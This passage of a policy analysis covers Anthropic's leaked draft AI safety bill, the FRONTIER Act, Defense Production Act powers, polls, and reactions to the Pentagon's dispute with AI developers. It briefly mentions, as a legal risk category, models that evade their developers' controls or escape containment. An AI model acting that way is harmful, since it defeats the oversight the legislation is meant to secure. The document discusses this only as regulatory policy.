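In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed making federal testing compulsory. Their bill would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations unless its developer takes part in an Energy Department evaluation program. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty as $1 million a day. The bill has not become law, and the June executive order left pre-release review voluntary.

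### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill among lawmakers, and Politico published the confidential text on October 16. A spokesperson said the bill put the policy framework Anthropic had promoted since June into legal language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The draft sets the same thresholds for deaths and damage as the FRONTIER Act, and the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before anyone could block the model.

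| | June directive | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Federal court, at Commerce's request |
| What must happen first | Nothing | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless too urgent | Commerce proves its case |
| Outside evaluators | None required | Licensed by Commerce | Registered with Commerce, but not licensed |
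| State AI safety laws | Not affected | Some overridden | Some overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Safety advocates objected most to the court's role and to the rules for evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

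Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The draft also gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would override state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules as models improved. Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its provisions on developers' security and on models that escape containment.

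*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply posted by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some provisions the company would like enacted. He defended the court's role because the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", but accepted that the bar must not be so high that officials never use the power. He also wrote that the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

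Anthropic's largest concession was on state laws. Cimino said a new version of the bill would make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company called the original wording "not precise enough".

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was not persuaded. He argued that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters can't be undone. In his view the government had already done this with Fable 5, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion", and a formal process with a quick route to court would be much better.

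The two sides disagree about which mistake is worse. Anthropic's draft could leave a dangerous model online while Commerce prepares its case, and the FRONTIER Act could keep a harmless one offline for 45 days. Congress could reduce both risks by letting Commerce order a model offline immediately but making it defend the order in court within a few days.

It is also unclear how much the draft would have protected Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that it does not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, Lutnick could still send a letter like the one in June.

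### Why companies that resist orders ask for laws

In the earlier inequality, complying is dangerous when it makes further demands more likely. A clear statute weakens that link, because officials can demand only what it allows, whether or not the company complied last time. A statute also applies to competitors, so if Congress prohibited a use, no rival could win the Pentagon's business by permitting it, and developers would not need to refuse jointly, which might break antitrust law.

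Anthropic's public argument is about safety. In his June essay, Amodei compared AI models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if something goes wrong. He proposed rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. The company also had business reasons to want predictable rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares to the public.

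People outside the companies also want a statute. In an essay for his institute, LawAI, Bullock objected to officials using powers that Congress never designed for AI, without due process for the company. He wanted legislation "as soon as possible".

Critics object that a company shouldn't write the rules it will have to follow. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) accused Anthropic of "trying to write its own laws" and called the idea that its bill would empower the government "a bad joke". Hashim saw the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted the company.

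Anthropic's influence may extend to other bills. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* (2026).

The draft's court requirement protects any developer from an official who acts on a grudge or weak evidence, a danger Anthropic had reason to take seriously after the California judgment. The critics' charge of self-interest is most convincing for the provision on self-certified evaluators, which offers no such protection and would mainly make oversight cheaper for developers.

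### Could the Defense Production Act force a company to change a model?

Whether the government can make a developer remove limits depends mostly on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defense and perform them before its other work. It applies to any company the president finds "capable of their performance". The maximum penalty for willful refusal is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, much less than for violating export controls, but a court can also order the company to comply.

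The government could use the act in three ways, and its legal position gets weaker with each. It could require Anthropic to supply the existing Claude Gov before serving other customers, to supply the same model without the two contractual limits, or to train a new model that refuses less.

The first is an ordinary use of the act. For the second, the government could argue that it would be ordering a product Anthropic already makes, with no change to the model. It could add that Congress wrote the law broadly so that suppliers could not hold up national defense over their preferred terms.

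Anthropic could reply that the act determines whose orders a company fills first, not what conditions it attaches to them. Commerce Department rules under the act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic had always prohibited the two uses, so it could call those limits regular terms. The government would answer that the phrase refers to commercial matters such as price and credit, and that Anthropic had already changed much of its usage policy for the military. Both readings are plausible.

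An order to retrain a model would be harder to defend. The same rules let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, and a Claude without its trained refusals would arguably be such an item. The government's best example is from 2020, when President Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. But the company was already preparing to make them, and no court tested the order.

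Anthropic could also argue that the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before officials claim a major new power. Judge Orenstein reasoned similarly in Apple's New York case. The government's position would be stronger than it was against Apple, since Congress wrote this act specifically to direct industry for national defense.

The First Amendment might protect the model's training as well. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. Anthropic trains Claude on written principles and could argue that an order to remove those principles would force it to express values it rejects. The government could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court let Congress make universities choose between admitting military recruiters and losing federal money. The Court treated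 that rule as regulating conduct, and a judge might similarly see a model on a classified network as a tool rather than its maker's speech.

A court would probably uphold an order for priority and might uphold one that removed the contractual limits, but would be less likely to make a company retrain its model. The government would also need the company's cooperation. The act's power to compel contracts does not extend to employment contracts, so researchers who objected to the retraining could resign.

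Congress could settle the matter by amending the act to specify whether such orders can override a supplier's limits on use. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so it could make this change at any renewal.

### Weapons, surveillance and designations

The FRONTIER Act would not have settled the February dispute either. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so it would not stop the Pentagon from using a model for any weapon or surveillance program that other laws allow.

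Congress has not banned lethal autonomous weapons and has mostly asked for information about them through the annual defense authorization act, which sets military policy. The act for fiscal year 2024 made the Pentagon report changes to its directive on autonomous weapons, and the act for fiscal year 2025 required annual reports on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves or deploys. Congress could use the same annual act to turn the directive's requirement of "appropriate" human judgment into law. The Pentagon could then no longer rewrite the standard by itself, although its lawyers would still be the first to decide what "appropriate" means.

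On surveillance, Congress has come close to addressing Amodei's worry about purchased data. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, 219 to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have barred police and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal records they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. Such a law would bind the agencies whichever company's model they used. Intelligence agencies opposed it because they use purchased data to find threats, and private buyers would still have had access to the same records.

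According to Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei used his essay to ask for restrictions on data brokers, limits on autonomous weapons inside the country and safeguards on the government's use of AI. These proposals are closer to what Anthropic fought for in February than the catastrophic risk rules in its draft bill are.

The FRONTIER Act does not change the two statutes that Hegseth used to designate Anthropic. Congress could reverse the D.C. Circuit's reading by amending § 4713 so that a limit openly stated in a supplier's contract does not count as a way to "manipulate" a product. Agencies could still stop buying from that supplier, but they could no longer use the limit to label it a security risk. The Pentagon would object that the amendment also protects a supplier whose stated limits make its product unreliable in combat.

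### What the November elections changed

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert from one of the law firms that sued over President Trump's orders, counted 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with some races undecided.

Those majorities are too small to settle the open questions alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. President Trump would therefore normally have to sign any limit on his own power to restrict models. He might do so in exchange for Congress overriding state AI laws, which his administration has long wanted.

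The new majorities can investigate without the president's signature. Warren could only ask Hegseth about the Pentagon's AI contracts, but from January Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. WilmerHale expects them to examine the limits on the military's use of AI and whether the Pentagon's relationships with developers influenced its purchases. They may also investigate companies' financial ties to the administration. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, citing Politico, reported that before the election House Democrats were preparing to create a special AI committee with subpoena power.

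WilmerHale advised companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A promise made to satisfy one official can help another build a case against the company. If Anthropic failed to keep the security promises it published in June, for example, the FTC could call them deceptive, and a congressional committee could demand the undisclosed terms behind them.

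The FRONTIER Act would increase this risk by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A company that expects such a law has reason to promise less now. But for a developer whose model is offline, the quickest way to restore it may be to promise what officials want, as Anthropic did in June.

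## Does public opinion change what companies and governments do?

In February and March 2026, more Americans wanted AI companies to be able to limit military use of their models than wanted the military to have unrestricted use. Many customers and employees also sided with Anthropic. OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract after a weekend of criticism, but Google and the Pentagon did not change their positions.

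### Polls on the Pentagon dispute

ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey that Morning Consult ran for the technology think tank on February 25, the day before Anthropic publicly refused. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a survey that Data for Progress ran for the group, which campaigns against surveillance. The Economist/YouGov (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked similar questions in March.

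| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | February 25, 1,976 adults | May companies restrict uses such as surveillance, or must they give the military full access? | 53 restrict, 29 full access |
| ITIF | Same | Should the government use emergency laws to make AI companies comply? | 45 oppose, 35 support |
| Demand Progress | March 6–8, 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53 no |
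| Demand Progress | Same | The same, for analyzing citizens' personal data | 66 no |
| The Economist/YouGov | March 6–9, 1,563 adult citizens | Should companies be able to restrict military use, or may the military use AI tools "any way it wants"? | 44 restrict, 25 any way, 32 not sure |
| Change Research | March 8–12, 1,541 registered voters | If a company objects to a military use, who decides? | 42 company, 23 compromise, 17 military |
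| Change Research | Same | Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47 Anthropic, 31 Hegseth |

Public support for the military depended heavily on how the question was worded. Change Research found both the lowest and the highest support, 17 and 31 percent, among the same voters. Support was higher when the question left out the compromise, named Hegseth and described his view that AI companies have a duty to support national defense.

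The public is also more likely to support companies' limits when they seem to involve no trade-off. In ITIF's poll, 67 percent agreed that companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government wants to use the product differently. When Morning Consult asked people to weigh those limits against full military access, support fell to 53 percent overall, and from 65 to 43 percent among Republicans.

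The Pentagon could fairly object that none of these questions offered its actual position, any *lawful* use, which sounds much better than "any way it wants." But the word "lawful" might also have misled people about what they were accepting. In ITIF's poll, 70 percent agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, yet the government can legally buy much of the data for such monitoring.

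Most poll questions that made people choose a side split them by party. YouGov (2026) reports that Democrats favored the companies by 64 to 10 percent and Republicans favored the military by 47 to 24 percent. The market research firm EMI-RS (2026) found almost no party gap when it asked whether people supported AI companies limiting government or military use; overall, 47 percent did and 20 percent didn't. When it asked about AI companies working with the government on defense, 31 percent were in favor and 32 percent against.

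In EMI-RS, support for the limits ranged from 36 percent in one supplier's panel to 52 percent in another's, which shows how much online polls can depend on where pollsters find their respondents. EMI-RS gives no dates or sample size.

Only 12 percent of people told Morning Consult that they had heard a lot about the dispute, and 56 percent had heard little or nothing. Support for company limits also did not mean that people trusted the companies. Asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 14 percent chose AI companies, the same share as chose the military, and 22 percent chose an independent scientific or ethics board.

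### Polls on weapons and surveillance

People object to some military uses of AI much more than others. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January, asking how appropriate six uses were, from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defense system, a use covered by Anthropic's weapons limit, had the least support in every country, but people did not reject military AI in general.

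American polls found similar views, although their questions don't always distinguish between the two sides' positions. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports on a Morning Consult survey of 2,200 adults, conducted from March 6 to 8 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. In that survey, 75 percent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. The Pentagon could agree with that statement too, since its own directive calls for "appropriate" human judgment.

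ITIF asked a more specific question and found that only 21 percent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent wanted it to research them without deploying them. In a University of Maryland survey, people read briefings and arguments from both sides before answering. CISSM, the university's center for security studies, reports that 74 percent favored a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81 percent in 2024, with no significant difference between the parties.

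Domestic surveillance may be the harder issue for the government. In the Demand Progress poll, 52 percent of Republicans opposed forcing companies to give the government unrestricted access to their systems to analyze citizens' data.

All the American polls with known dates predate the June order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They are a poor guide to opinion on blocking models, because someone who opposes forcing a company to supply a model might still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous one.

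### Apple refused with less public support

Public opinion was less favorable to Apple in 2016. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,002 adults from February 18 to 21, just after Apple published its letter to customers. Pew mentioned both the FBI's investigation and Apple's concern about other users' security, then asked whether Apple should unlock the San Bernardino phone. Fifty-one percent said it should, and 38 percent said it should not. That month, Reuters/Ipsos pollsters asked instead whether people agreed with Apple's decision to oppose the court order, and 46 percent agreed while 35 percent disagreed.

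Apple asked the court to cancel the order on February 25, three days after Pew published its result. Apple could ignore the general public more easily than its own customers, and Pew found iPhone owners almost evenly divided. Neither case suggests that a company needs majority support to refuse a government demand, since Apple refused while opinion leaned against it in one major poll and Anthropic refused when opinion leaned its way.

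Most of this evidence also appeared too late to have influenced Anthropic's refusal. ITIF published its poll on the day Amodei refused, and the other American polls on the dispute followed in March or later.

### What customers did

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On Saturday, February 28, the day after OpenAI announced its deal, nearly four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT as on the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775 percent. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that day, and on March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

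The effect on ChatGPT's use was much smaller. Its daily US users fell by 13 percent on the Saturday and 5 percent on the Sunday, but were only 2 percent below their level a week earlier. Lee reports the uninstalls only as percentages, without totals, so a large jump may have involved a small share of users. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's.

Claude was already becoming more popular before the refusal. It ranked 124th in the US app store on January 28 and had climbed roughly 100 places by February 22, before Hegseth's ultimatum. The refusal and the publicity around it seem to have sped up this rise. Claude's US downloads grew by 37 percent on February 27 and 51 percent the next day, and the last 20 or so places probably took far more downloads than the first 100.

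### What employees did

By February 27, nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 Google employees had signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to The Decoder. They asked their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. More than 100 Google AI employees separately asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits. The open letter had nearly 900 signatures by March 10, Fortune (2026) reported, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, had resigned over its deal.

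The campaign also reached workers at Amazon and Microsoft, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Both companies were on the Pentagon's May 1 list of suppliers for classified networks.

In the California case, a brief from AI workers supported Anthropic's claim that the penalties would discourage speech. But the government had not disputed this, so the brief probably did not change the result.

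### Did any of this change a decision?

The best example of a company responding to public opinion is OpenAI's amendment of its US defense contract on March 2, three days after it announced the deal. The Intercept (2026) reported that the first contract had drawn wide criticism for vague terms. Altman then posted that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", according to MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026). The amendment explicitly covered commercially acquired data, the subject of one of the main objections.

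Public pressure probably led OpenAI to amend the contract, or at least to do it sooner. OpenAI had been willing to sign without the new text on Friday, and the main thing that changed by Monday was the public reaction. Still, OpenAI might have made the change without that pressure. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Altman had said this before the deal, so the new text brought the contract closer to a position the company already held.

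OpenAI did not change the weapons clause, although critics had objected to that too. ChatGPT lost few users, so the company was probably responding more to criticism from staff and experts, or to fear of larger losses, than to the losses themselves.

OpenAI also needed the Pentagon to agree to the revision, and the Pentagon, which had just lost Anthropic as a willing supplier, had reason to keep its replacement. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), the two sides had not formally signed the revision as of March 3, so they may still have been negotiating when OpenAI published it.

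Pressure on Google had no visible effect. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent a letter on April 27 asking the chief executive to reject classified military work. Google amended its contract that day to allow such work. The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, but Google did not reverse its decision the way it had with Project Maven.

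Google's deal attracted less attention than OpenAI's. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal because the company had never clearly announced it. He suspected Google hoped people had moved on after the backlash against OpenAI. If so, OpenAI made it easier for Google to sign by taking most of the criticism.

The Pentagon kept insisting on any lawful use of the AI, without limits set by the company. The administration had little reason in the polls to give way, because its own voters supported it. In Change Research's poll, 62 percent of Republicans sided with Hegseth and 14 percent with Anthropic. Democrats' gains in November may matter more than the polls, since they give the party subpoena power.

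### Could Anthropic afford to refuse?

Anthropic's growth in 2026 shows that it could afford to lose the contract. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. By Anthropic's count, the customers whose annual spending passed $1 million between late February and early April spend at least $500 million a year in total, although many may have been spending almost as much before.

The growth doesn't show that Anthropic could have survived the full penalty. Hegseth's ban threatened its business with every military contractor, but a court blocked the ban after four weeks. Anthropic had also raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion shortly before the dispute, according to Fortune (2026). A smaller developer might not have survived a month in which its customers didn't know whether they could keep using its product.

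The refusal also probably explains little of the growth. Businesses provide about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to a company figure reported in ARY News' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, so people who downloaded Claude in protest can account for only a small part of the growth. The designation also gave business customers a reason to avoid Anthropic. The simplest explanation is that most businesses bought Claude because it was useful for their work.

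*Pathways to AGI* (2026) is more cautious, leaving open whether commercial gains will make up for the lost government revenue, and whether Anthropic acted from conviction, for marketing or to reach a compromise. Good sales can't show which motive it had, because Anthropic did not know in February how customers would react.

### The legal effect of going public

Anthropic's publicity helped cause the penalty but also became the basis of the company's speech claim. Emails from the negotiations show that Amodei and Michael were concerned about the "noise" in the press. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later treated officials' complaints about publicity as direct evidence of retaliation.

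If Anthropic had refused in private and officials had punished it without mentioning the press, the company would have had much less evidence of their motive. But publicity did not protect it in the D.C. Circuit, where the judges blamed the punishment on the refusal itself.

A company deciding whether to speak out has to weigh the added risk of a penalty against the better chance that courts will overturn it. Suppose the government penalizes 20 percent of private refusals, and courts overturn a quarter of those penalties. A company that refuses privately then has a 15 percent chance of a lasting penalty. If speaking out raises the chance of a penalty to 50 percent, courts would have to overturn more than 70 percent of penalties to bring the chance of a lasting one below 15 percent. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the customers and allies that publicity can bring.
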